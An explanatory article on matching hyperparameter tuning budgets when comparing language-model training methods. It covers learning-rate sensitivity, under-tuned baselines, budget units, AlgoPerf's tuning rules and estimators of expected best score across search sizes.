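# Matching Hyperparameter Budgets When Comparing Training Methods for Language Models

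## Why tuning effort decides comparisons between training methods

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training method adjusts. The method determines the training data, the error score to be reduced (the loss), and how each step changes the parameters. Researchers usually support a new method by training one model with it and another with an established method (the baseline), testing both on the same tasks, and attributing the difference in results to the new method.

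Researchers often credit a training method for gains that came from tuning. Every method has settings that researchers must choose before training, and a mediocre method with well-chosen settings can beat a better one with bad settings. If researchers try fifty settings for their own method and one for the baseline, the result reflects the extra tuning as much as any difference between the methods.

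### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, and each stage has its own competing methods. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. For the open model family Olmo 3, this text was about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Pretraining accounts for most of the training cost. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts its share at over 95% for DeepSeek V3. The competing methods at this stage are mostly optimizers, the rules that turn an error signal into a change of parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer.

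Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions by continuing next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. Olmo 3's reasoning variant used about 2.3 million such pairs. Fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is small and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

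Preference learning uses pairs of responses that people or other models have compared. In the older method, developers first train a reward model to predict which response a judge would prefer, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), to increase the language model's reward. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, fine-tunes the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses.

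Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final number in a maths solution is correct. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while preserving its other abilities.

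### Hyperparameters, runs and seeds

Training adjusts a model's parameters but not its hyperparameters, which someone fixes beforehand. These include the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each step), the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero), and any constants specific to the method. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and a run is the training of one model with one configuration and one random seed.

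The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and these can noticeably change its score. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained model, hundreds of times per task with identical hyperparameters, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their best run scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model. On a paraphrase test, their best run scored 91.4, above the 90.9 of the strongest of three newer models, though those models had not been run hundreds of times.

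Tuning means trying configurations and keeping the best. The search space is the set of configurations that may be tried, and the tuning budget is the amount of effort used to try them, measured in runs, compute or human effort. Grid search tries every combination of a few listed values, random search draws combinations at random, and adaptive search uses the results so far to pick the next try. Many researchers adjust settings by hand. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) rates this as the least reproducible method, since different people make different decisions.

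### Why the learning rate usually matters most

The learning rate, written η, sets the size of each step. In plain gradient descent the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ),

where θ stands for the parameters and g for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A case with one parameter makes the stakes clear. Let the loss be ½λθ², a bowl whose steepness is λ. The gradient is λθ, so every step multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ). At η = 1/λ a single step lands on the minimum. At η = 2/λ the step jumps to the mirror-image point on the other side of the bowl and gains nothing, and above that each step lands farther out and training diverges. At a hundredth of 1/λ, each step covers 1% of the remaining distance.

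A real loss surface has different curvature in different directions, and the largest curvature limits the step size, so the best learning rate scales roughly with its inverse. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this classical argument to explain why methods need different learning rates. A method that changes the initialization, the architecture or the update rule also changes the curvature during training, so there is no reason to expect its best learning rate to match the baseline's.

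Practitioners agree on which hyperparameters matter most. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, ranks the learning rate first, batch size second and everything else well behind. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of pretraining with scarce data, varied the amount of Arabic text, the learning rate and the weight decay. The amount of Arabic text alone explained 58% of the variation in final loss, the learning rate alone explained 4%, and the interaction between the two explained another 37%. Weight decay explained under 0.1%. The learning rate therefore mattered far more than weight decay, but less than the amount of data. Its effect also depended heavily on how much data there was, so a learning rate that worked on one dataset is a weak guide to the best value for another.

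### An invented example

Suppose two methods, A and B, fine-tune the same model, and someone measures test accuracy (in percent) at five learning rates. The numbers are made up.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 52 | 44 |
| 0.00003 | 58 | 51 |
| 0.0001 | 61 | 57 |
| 0.0003 | 55 | 62 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 54 |

A lab that runs both methods at a learning rate of 0.0001 reports that A wins by 4 points, while a lab that runs both at 0.0003 reports that B wins by 7. Both labs report honestly and their shared settings seem fair, but the learning rate they chose determines the winner. With per-method tuning, where each method gets its own search, B leads by 62 to 61, a gap that a change of seed could easily produce.

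Now suppose the inventors of B search all five rates for B but run A only at 0.00003, because an earlier paper used that rate. They report a gain of 4 points, of which 3 come from the baseline's bad learning rate. Searching separately for each method can also mislead if the search space is too narrow. If it stops at 0.0001, A wins by 61 to 57, because the search never reaches the rates where B does well. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) concluded that the search space might be the most important single factor behind the optimizer rankings published at the time, and they reversed some of those rankings by changing it.

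Real training methods can need very different hyperparameters. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed about tenfold between plain LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that starts from other matrices. The best weight decay also varied in experiments by Wen and colleagues, from about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW to about 0.6 for Lion. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a tuning guide, gives the general rule that every hyperparameter held fixed adds a caveat to the conclusion, which may not hold at other values.

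### Why baselines get less tuning

The most obvious reason baselines get less tuning is that tuning takes a lot of compute, so researchers have to cut back somewhere. Each configuration takes at least one run, and trying every combination of five values for each of six hyperparameters would take 5⁶, or 15,625, configurations. Nobody trains a large language model that many times. Reinforcement learning takes even more compute because the model must generate fresh answers throughout training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an accounting of Olmo 3's energy use, found that generating these answers took most of the time and energy of the reinforcement learning stage, and this work has to be repeated for each new configuration.

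Researchers also have less incentive to tune baselines well, because a strong baseline makes their new method look worse. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, name this disincentive alongside the expense and difficulty of tuning. They study reinforcement learning for games with hidden information, such as Liar's Dice, where PPO had appeared in the literature only as a losing baseline. They also suspect confirmation bias, since researchers who believed that PPO could not work in these games had little reason to keep searching after a poor result. The settings that might have worked also had more entropy regularization (a term that rewards keeping choices random) than people usually use in single-agent problems.

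Researchers can tune their own method more than the baseline without acting in bad faith. While developing the method, they run it repeatedly, fix what fails and keep what helps, and all of that is tuning even if nobody counts it. They take the baseline as finished and use settings someone else chose.

Those settings often come from a different problem. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. In pretraining, Wen and colleagues traced a widely used AdamW baseline to the published GPT-3 recipe, which several later optimizer papers had adopted. Retuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. The speedups reported for new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times, so leaving one baseline setting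 untuned could account for a gain of that size.

Copied values also fail when the benchmark or the model changes. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) cites earlier findings that unlearning methods need much smaller learning rates to stay stable on the RWKU benchmark than on a question-answering dataset. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) applied the best configuration for a small network unchanged to wider ones trained from scratch, using an artificial regression task rather than text. Results got worse as the difference in size grew. The *Learning rate* page of Google's tuning guide recommends copying the procedure that produced a learning-rate schedule rather than the schedule itself.

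Some authors now check whether poor tuning explains a baseline's low score. *Frontier Learning* (2026) proposes a way to train reasoning models on problems at the edge of their ability. It swept six learning rates for two of its baselines on one task, which is more checking than most of the LoRA papers did. Neither baseline rose above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method, and the learning rate the paper had already used was the best or joint best for both. The sweep used one seed and left every other hyperparameter fixed, so it rules out only a poorly chosen learning rate as the explanation for the gap.

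### Two early demonstrations

The problem is older than today's language models. In 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design for a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Newer designs had overtaken it on the benchmarks. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retuned the LSTM and two of its successors with an automatic search, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

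Melis and colleagues mainly report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of mostly newspaper text, the Recurrent Highway Network had a published perplexity of 65.4, against 69.0 for the best earlier LSTM in their table. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the highway network reached 62.2 and the LSTM 58.3. Changing seeds moved results by only about 0.4, and they treated a gap of 1.0 as solid. They attributed the reversal to the highway network's inventors having already tuned it more heavily, which left the LSTM with more to gain. They called this uneven tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model. On a third dataset, where models predict individual characters, the two designs performed about equally well.

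Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real. Researchers had proposed many variants of the original GAN and claimed that each was an improvement. For each of seven GANs, including the two original versions, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random hyperparameter configurations on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times with new seeds. The settings that the inventors suggested were not enough, and the models needed tuning on each dataset. The study concluded that no variant consistently beat the "non-saturating" GAN, the better of the two original versions.

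Their own table doesn't fully fit that conclusion. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though on one of them the gap was far smaller than the spread between seeds. A firmer finding is that a "bad" GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget, so a claim that one method is better means little unless we know how much tuning each received. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) soon made a related argument about optimizers, that any fair assessment should include the effort of finding good settings.

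Researchers who compare training methods have to decide how to give each method comparable tuning effort when the methods differ in their number of hyperparameters and the compute needed per run. They also have to decide how to measure the tuned models' performance. For small two-player games, they can use exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent wins on average against a fixed policy. Nobody can compute exploitability for language models, so researchers have to use substitutes.

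## What it means for two methods to get the same tuning budget

Researchers can measure a tuning budget by the number of configurations tried, compute, wall-clock time, or hours of human work. These measures would be roughly equivalent if every run took the same compute and time and one person did all the work. Runs of different methods rarely take the same compute and time, so two budgets that are equal by one measure are usually unequal by another.

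### Runs, compute, clock time and human effort

Suppose a lab owns ten GPUs, the processors used for training. One run of method A takes one GPU 10 hours, and one run of method B takes one GPU 40 hours, perhaps because B has to generate fresh answers as it trains.

| Rule | Configurations of A | Configurations of B | GPU-hours for A | GPU-hours for B | Hours on the clock for A | Hours on the clock for B |
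|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations each | 20 | 20 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 80 |
| 400 GPU-hours each | 40 | 10 | 400 | 400 | 40 | 40 |

If each run of method B uses four times as much compute as a run of method A, then giving both methods the same number of configurations gives B four times the total compute, while giving them equal compute lets B try only a quarter as many configurations. Both rules are valid. Someone who wants to know which method is better after an equally thorough search should match the number of configurations. Someone with a fixed amount of compute should match GPU-hours, because A's lower compute per run is a real advantage.

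Clock time depends on the hardware as well as the method. A lab that rents 100 GPUs can try 100 configurations of B in the same 40 hours that one configuration takes. *DEEPOBS* (Schneider, Balles and Hennig, 2019), which presents a benchmark package for optimizers, notes that clock time is also hard to reproduce. Many researchers count gradient evaluations instead, but that leaves out any extra work an optimizer does at each step. *DEEPOBS* recommends timing the new optimizer and plain gradient descent for a few steps on the same machine, then multiplying the step count by the ratio of the two times.

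Runs and GPU-hours can also disagree as measures of budget in real comparisons. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model reads the training curves of a GRPO run and proposes the next configuration, usually continuing from a saved copy of the partly trained model. The paper compares this system with random search, grid search and a general-purpose coding agent that did the same job with more freedom. Random and grid search got 8 full runs each, while LLMZero got up to 16 runs but stopped most of them early. Across four tasks, LLMZero used 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours, compared with 4,543 to 16,846 for random and grid search.

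The coding agent got much less because its fees for calling a language model came to $3,545, against $48 for LLMZero. Fang and colleagues therefore limited it to 6 to 9 runs and about 490 to 710 GPU-hours. They call the compute budget matched in their abstract, but in an appendix they decline to claim a match in GPU-hours, because achieving one would have cost over $10,000 per task in fees. Instead they looked at LLMZero's results after its first 8 runs, and it still beat the agent on all four tasks, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Each task had at most 500 test questions, so gaps that small could be chance. The comparison is roughly fair in number of runs, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare with equal compute or equal money.

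Even a simple count of runs needs rules about what to count. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, test AI systems that do language-model research on their own, and allow each search up to 100 experiments. An experiment counts once it starts using the GPU, even if it then crashes. That seems right, since a method whose runs often fail takes more compute to tune. Some systems use far fewer experiments than the limit allows. Arbor used an average of 14.7 when it ran on the model GPT-6 Astra, while two others used all 100.

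Human effort is the hardest unit to count. It includes debugging, reading loss curves and running preliminary experiments to decide where to search, and papers seldom report any of it. Two methods with 20 reported runs each can therefore differ greatly in how much tuning they received.

### Shared settings, equal tries and tuning to a plateau

With shared settings, every method uses the same hyperparameter values. This design needs at most one search, so it takes little compute and is easy to describe. It favours whichever method the values suit, which is often the older method if the values come from a published recipe and the newer one if its inventors picked them. Shared settings are still useful for showing what happens when someone swaps the method in an existing recipe and changes nothing else.

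One option is to try the same number of configurations for each method, while letting the hyperparameter values differ between methods. Lucic and colleagues tried 100 configurations for each GAN, and Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 for each algorithm in their games. This design favours methods with few hyperparameters, because a small search covers them well, and methods that need more compute per run, because the extra compute isn't counted. Schneider and colleagues ask for equal compute instead, particularly when optimizers differ in their number of hyperparameters. If the optimizers use about the same compute per run, equal compute gives each about the same number of tries.

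The third design is to tune each method until its score stops improving. This uses the same stopping rule for every method and compares them near their best. It favours methods that are hard to tune, since a method that needs 500 runs to reach its best score gets 500 runs, even though a lab that can only do ten runs will not reach that score.

A plateau is also hard to recognise. Suppose a random search has tried 20 configurations and will stop if the next 5 bring no improvement. Each of the 25 is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best is among the last 5 is 5/25, or 20%. The search will therefore stop 80% of the time, however much better the untried configurations are. Dodge and colleagues found that the best score in their BERT experiments was still rising slowly after hundreds of runs, even though they varied only the seed. In practice, researchers who tune to a plateau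 stop when they lose patience, which may happen sooner with the baseline.

For a claim about which method to use, the best default seems to be to give each method equal tuning compute and report how many configurations each one tried. Giving each method the same number of configurations is easier to defend when their runs use similar amounts of compute. Running both methods with the same hyperparameter values is hard to defend as evidence that one is better, unless someone has checked that the best values for each are similar.

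### One hyperparameter or three

A search of 27 runs is thorough for a method with one hyperparameter but sparse for a method with three. If the only hyperparameter is a learning rate that could lie anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.001, 27 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale are each about 30% above the last. With three hyperparameters, a 27-run grid has only three values of each, and neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of 32. In the previous section's invented example, accuracy changed by several points when the learning rate changed by only a factor of three.

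Random search has a similar problem. Suppose the good values fill a fifth of each hyperparameter's range. With one hyperparameter, 27 random draws find a good value with probability 1 − (4/5)²⁷, or 99.8%. With three hyperparameters that must all be good at once, each draw succeeds with probability 1/125, so the probability that at least one of 27 draws succeeds is 1 − (124/125)²⁷, or about 20%. Raising that to 99.8% would take about 750 draws.

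That is close to a worst case, because hyperparameters rarely matter equally. Weight decay, for example, hardly mattered in *Mix, Don't Tune*. If only the learning rate matters, a random search over three hyperparameters still tries 27 learning rates, while the grid tries only three, nine times each. So how much harder an extra hyperparameter makes tuning depends on how sensitive the method is to it, and one that barely matters hurts random search less than grid search.

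Fang and colleagues compared two searches of 8 runs each. The random search varied eight hyperparameters, while the grid search varied only the learning rate and the LoRA rank. The grid search scored higher on questions about biomedical papers (39.0% against 37.6%), and the random search scored higher on general science (55.8% against 53.0%). Each test had only about 500 questions, so either gap could be noise. Eight runs were too few to show which search was better, and presumably too few to tune GRPO thoroughly with either one.

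### What ranges and defaults bring into the search

Researchers choose the search space before the first counted run, and that choice can affect the result more than the runs themselves. If two researchers each have a budget of three runs, one who knows that the method works best near a learning rate of 0.0001 will search around that value and find a good one, while one who doesn't know this may use all three runs on values that fail.

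*Stay Tuned* (Halfon, Gretz and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such knowledge helps by fine-tuning two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 15 datasets in over 10,000 runs. It compared three ways of choosing the configuration: published defaults, one configuration that had done well on the other datasets, and the best configuration from a full grid search on the dataset itself. The average scores for Mistral on text classification with 100 training examples were as follows.

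| Source of the settings | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | 3.9 | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| One configuration from other datasets | 58.6 | 63.8 | 5.2 |
| Best of the grid on each dataset | 68.6 | 70.6 | 2.1 |

A comparison using default hyperparameters would show LoRA beating full fine-tuning by 45 points, but after tuning its lead is 2 points. Halfon and colleagues found no published recommendation for full fine-tuning, so they used the default learning rate of a popular software library, which was five times the highest value in their search. LoRA's default came from Mistral's example and was much closer to a good value. Almost all of the 45-point gap came from the bad default for full fine-tuning.

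The middle row uses a single run per dataset, but that run relies on the thousands of runs that produced the recommendation. Halfon and colleagues also tested longer lists of recommended configurations. In three of their four combinations of model and method, results barely improved after the first four configurations. Because four well-informed runs can do about as well as a large search, readers learn little from "we tried four configurations" unless the paper also explains how the authors chose them.

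A good starting point also helps an adaptive search. LLMZero started each search from a GRPO recipe already tuned on other tasks, and on all four main tasks its best result descended from that recipe. In a smaller experiment, Fang and colleagues deliberately gave it a bad default, with too strong a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best accuracy after 16 runs was 56.1%, compared with 61.5% from the normal default. The search used several of its runs to recover part of the accuracy lost to the bad default.

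The two methods' ranges can also differ in size. Halfon and colleagues set separate ranges for each method after preliminary experiments, as per-method tuning requires. For Mistral, the values they list give 48 configurations for full fine-tuning and 144 for LoRA, because LoRA adds a rank and a scaling constant. One could argue that LoRA got three times the tuning, or that the comparison is fair because both methods got a full grid and each LoRA run needs less hardware. With a final lead of 2 points, it is hard to rule out that the extra tuning explains the result.

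### When the best value lies at the edge

If the best learning rate in a search is the highest or lowest one tried, a rate outside the range might score better, so the tuned score is only a lower limit on what the method can do. Researchers should extend the range in that direction until the score falls on both sides of the best value.

In the invented example in the previous section, both methods scored best at 0.0001, where the search stopped, and extending the range improved only B's best score. When a method scores best at the edge of its range, its search is unfinished, though there may be no better value beyond the edge. Leaving one method's search unfinished can reverse the ranking.

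The recommendations from Halfon and colleagues have this problem. All four of their top LoRA configurations for Mistral use a learning rate of 0.00005, the lowest they tried. For Llama, the top LoRA configuration also uses the lowest learning rate, and three of the top four for full fine-tuning use the highest. These configurations were chosen for doing well across many datasets, not for being the best on each one, so they are indirect evidence. But they suggest that lower rates for LoRA, and higher ones for full fine-tuning of Llama, might have scored better. The paper's advice to prefer LoRA still holds on cost, but its finding that the two methods score about equally is less secure.

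Researchers can't apply the edge test to every hyperparameter. Halfon and colleagues tried 5 and 10 passes over the data, and with only two values, the better one is always at an edge. Extending every range would multiply the compute needed, so it makes sense to start with the learning rate, which usually matters most.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

The same compute can pay for a few complete runs or for many partial ones. Dodge and colleagues worked out the trade for fine-tuning BERT in 2020. In their scheme, a researcher starts t runs, checks them all after a fraction f of training, and continues only the best p. Measured in full runs, the cost is

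tf + p(1 − f).

With a budget of 20 full runs on MRPC, a paraphrase test, the best plan was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training, and finish the other 11. That uses as much compute as 20 full runs (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). Across datasets and budgets, the best plans started many more runs than they finished, and finished about half as many as the budget would have allowed without early stopping. The improvement over 20 complete runs was small but fairly consistent.

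Dodge and colleagues found these plans by repeatedly resampling completed runs, so they chose 41 and 11 with hindsight. All the runs also used the same hyperparameters. On the small datasets, some seeds failed outright, often early enough in training to be easy to drop. Configurations with different learning rates are harder to judge early. A low rate may start slowly and finish well, and a rate that falls quickly to zero can look good at first because training settles sooner.

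Chen and colleagues saw an early lead disappear in this way when they took training programs that had won searches with 10-minute runs and retrained them for an hour. After 30 minutes, one of these programs had reached a quality that the standard program took about 48 minutes to reach. By 60 minutes the standard program was ahead, at 0.930 bits per byte against 0.948 (lower is better). The search winner's learning rate had fallen to its minimum after about 27 minutes, so it had little left to gain. Researchers who tune two methods with short runs and then report long ones may favour the method whose best settings change least with the length of training.

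In another experiment, Chen and colleagues split a budget of 20 GPU-hours in four ways. Each search looked for the smallest language model that stayed below 2.0 bits per byte, a very loose quality limit.

| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the smallest model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3,194,960 | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11,542,672 | 1.06 |
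| 100 minutes | 12 | 7,864,464 | 1.15 |

The search with the most candidates found a model 26 times smaller than the one from the next best split, though it barely met the limit. Chen and colleagues warn that the table doesn't establish a causal effect or a best allocation, because the training time, the number of candidates, the programs explored and the quality reached all changed together. Each split had only one search, and the last row breaks the trend. The table still shows that searches using equal GPU-hours can be very different, so a paper that matches total compute should also report how that compute was divided.

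Stopping runs early can save a lot of compute if the weak ones are identified reliably. Every 15 minutes, LLMZero compares each run's curves with those of the best run so far to decide whether to continue it. On a music theory test, Fang and colleagues got 82.2% accuracy with this feature and 82.8% without it, but the search without it was less than a third as compute-efficient. If only one method in a comparison gets this kind of early stopping, it will get far more tries from the same number of GPU-hours.

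### The skill of the tuner

Two people with the same number of runs, the same compute and the same ranges can still get different results. This is easier to study with language models than with human researchers, because it is easier to swap one model for another and hold the rest fixed. Fang and colleagues kept LLMZero's search procedure and 16-run budget fixed and changed only the model that proposed configurations and decided when to stop. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the music theory test.

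| Tuner | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (default GRPO, no search) | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 |

With 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gaps between Haiku and no search and between Sonnet and Opus could both be chance. The 22-point gap between Haiku and Opus is far too large to come from test sampling alone, although repeating each search would show how much luck in the search contributed. Taken at face value, the choice of tuner changed the score by more than the 17.5 points that the best search gained over no search.

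A tuner's results also depend on the information it receives. When Fang and colleagues showed Opus only the reward, hiding everything else, including gradient sizes and drift from the original model, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. Researchers who know their own method well are like the fully informed tuner, because they know which curve to watch and what to change when it goes wrong. With an unfamiliar baseline, they may see only a bad final score.

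Using the same tuner for every method helps, but the tuner may be more familiar with some methods than others. If the tuner is a language model, its training data probably included a lot about AdamW and nothing about an optimizer invented last month. Random search prevents this familiarity from affecting the choice of each configuration. It can still affect the choice of search ranges, but readers can at least inspect those.

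### AlgoPerf's tuning rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, specifies most of these choices in its rules. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers measure how fast it reaches a target score on a range of workloads, each a particular model and dataset. The original version, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), had 8 known workloads and 8 held-out ones. The rules allow two ways of handling hyperparameters.

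Under external tuning, an entrant submits a list of hyperparameters and a search space. The organisers then search that space with a small, fixed number of trials. They use quasirandom search, which spreads its points more evenly than independent random draws, and count only the fastest configuration on each workload. The budget is a number of trials, and a method with more hyperparameters gets no extra ones. The entrant must use the same search space for every workload, so they can't tailor the ranges to a particular dataset. Experiments the entrant runs before submission don't count toward the budget.

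Under self-tuning, the budget is measured in time. Nobody tunes the algorithm from outside. It may adjust its own settings as it trains, but the time spent on any adjustment or search counts toward the budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a version in which entrants supply one fixed configuration for all nine workloads, and the time limit is 1.5 times the one for external tuning.

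The final score combines results across workloads. According to *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the consortium that runs AlgoPerf, each submission gets a curve showing the share of workloads on which it reached the target within a given multiple of the fastest submission's time. The score is the area under that curve, so a method can't score well just by winning one workload by a huge margin. A submission that is fastest on half the workloads and takes twice as long as the fastest submission on the rest has a curve that starts at 50% and jumps to 100% at a multiple of two.

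*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the first competition, where results differed considerably between the two rulesets. Five submissions beat the baseline under external tuning. Under self-tuning, only the winner was competitive, and the rest scored well below a baseline that the organisers had tuned specifically for that ruleset. This suggests that improving on a strong baseline is much easier when the hyperparameter search doesn't count against the submission, although the two rulesets had different entries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning budget.

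*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* argues that self-tuning matters most for large training jobs, where sweeps take too much money, energy and time. Pretraining a large language model is such a job. A lab that can do it only once at full size cares more about a method's score on the first trial than about its best score after 100. External tuning better fits a researcher who fine-tunes small models and can do a few dozen runs.

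## How to pick and report the best run without favouring one method

A hyperparameter search produces one score per configuration for each method. Papers often report only each method's highest score. That score depends on n, the number of configurations tried, so it means little unless the paper also gives n.

### Why the best score rises with the number of tries

Trying another configuration can raise the best score but never lower it. Let F(v) be the probability that one random configuration scores v or less. The best of n independent configurations scores v or less only if all n do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so the best score becomes more likely to exceed v.

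*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports that if scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. Suppose two identical methods average 60 across configurations, with a standard deviation of 5. A lab that tries 4 configurations of one and 16 of the other will, on average, get best scores of about 65 and 69. It could publish a gain of almost 4 points for a method that is no better than the baseline.

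The expected best score is the average score of the best of n configurations drawn at random from a method's search space. Researchers could measure it by repeating the search many times, but few have the compute to do so. *Show Your Work*, the 2019 paper that introduced the measure to language research, showed that one random search of N runs is enough to estimate it for every n up to N. Plotting the estimates against n lets readers look up the result for their own budget.

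Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the tuning budget. *Show Your Work* tried 50 configurations each of logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets below 10 tries, and the network did for larger budgets. The same paper compared freezing the parameters of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, with fine-tuning them. Earlier work had recommended freezing, which did better with tuning budgets between about 6 hours and a day, but fine-tuning did better with larger budgets such as 10 days.

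### Two ways to estimate it

Sort the N scores from lowest to highest and call the i-th lowest sᵢ. *Show Your Work* estimates F(v) by the share of the N scores that are v or less, so F(sᵢ) is i/N. The probability that the best of n tries is exactly sᵢ is then (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the first estimator:

Σᵢ sᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

This is equivalent to writing the scores on N cards, drawing n cards with replacement, and averaging the highest card over all possible draws.

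Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, draw the cards without replacement instead. There are C(N, n) possible sets of n cards. The highest card in a set is sᵢ if the set contains sᵢ and its other n − 1 cards come from the i − 1 lower ones, which can happen in C(i − 1, n − 1) ways. The second estimator is therefore

Σᵢ sᵢ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The average of the best scores from all sets of n runs out of the N is an unbiased estimate of the expected best score from a random search of n tries, meaning that it is correct on average over many searches. Any n of the N runs form a random search of n tries, so each set's best score is an unbiased estimate, and so is the average over all the sets.

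Suppose five configurations of method A score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and five configurations of method B score 40, 50, 60, 66 and 70. For n = 2 there are 10 pairs, and the unbiased weights from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10. The estimates are

A: (61 + 2 × 62 + 3 × 63 + 4 × 64)/10 = 63.0

B: (50 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 66 + 4 × 70)/10 = 64.8.

With replacement there are 25 ordered draws, and the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. These give 62.8 for A and 63.3 for B.

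| n | A, unbiased | B, unbiased | A, with replacement | B, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.0 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 67.3 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 63.6 | 68.1 |

If a paper reported only the best scores, B would appear to win by 70 to 64. With just one run, though, A is better by almost 5 points on average. With two runs, B is ahead on average but riskier, since 3 of its 10 pairs have a best score of 60 or less, while every pair of A runs has a best score of at least 61. It therefore helps to show the spread around the curve as well as the average.

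### Objections to the first estimator

Tang and colleagues proved that the first estimator is too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary. Drawing with replacement can pick the same card twice, which wastes a draw. Five draws from five cards include all five only about 4% of the time, so B's estimate in the table is 68.1 for n = 5 even though the best of its five runs scored 70.

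The error is larger for methods whose scores vary more. At n = 2 the first estimator lowers B's estimate by 1.5 points and A's by only 0.2, so B's lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5. Tang and colleagues showed that the bias can reverse a ranking, using simulations built from real results for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough tries. With 25 runs of each, the average estimate for budgets of 20 to 25 tries wrongly put the simpler network ahead.

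Tang and colleagues also object that a sample of scores rarely includes the best score a method can reach. If 4% of all configurations would beat the best one found so far, a new search of 25 tries has a 64% chance of finding one, but the first estimator sets that chance to zero. This makes it hard to attach a confidence interval. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the observed scores many times. They found that with 50 runs, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at n = 20.

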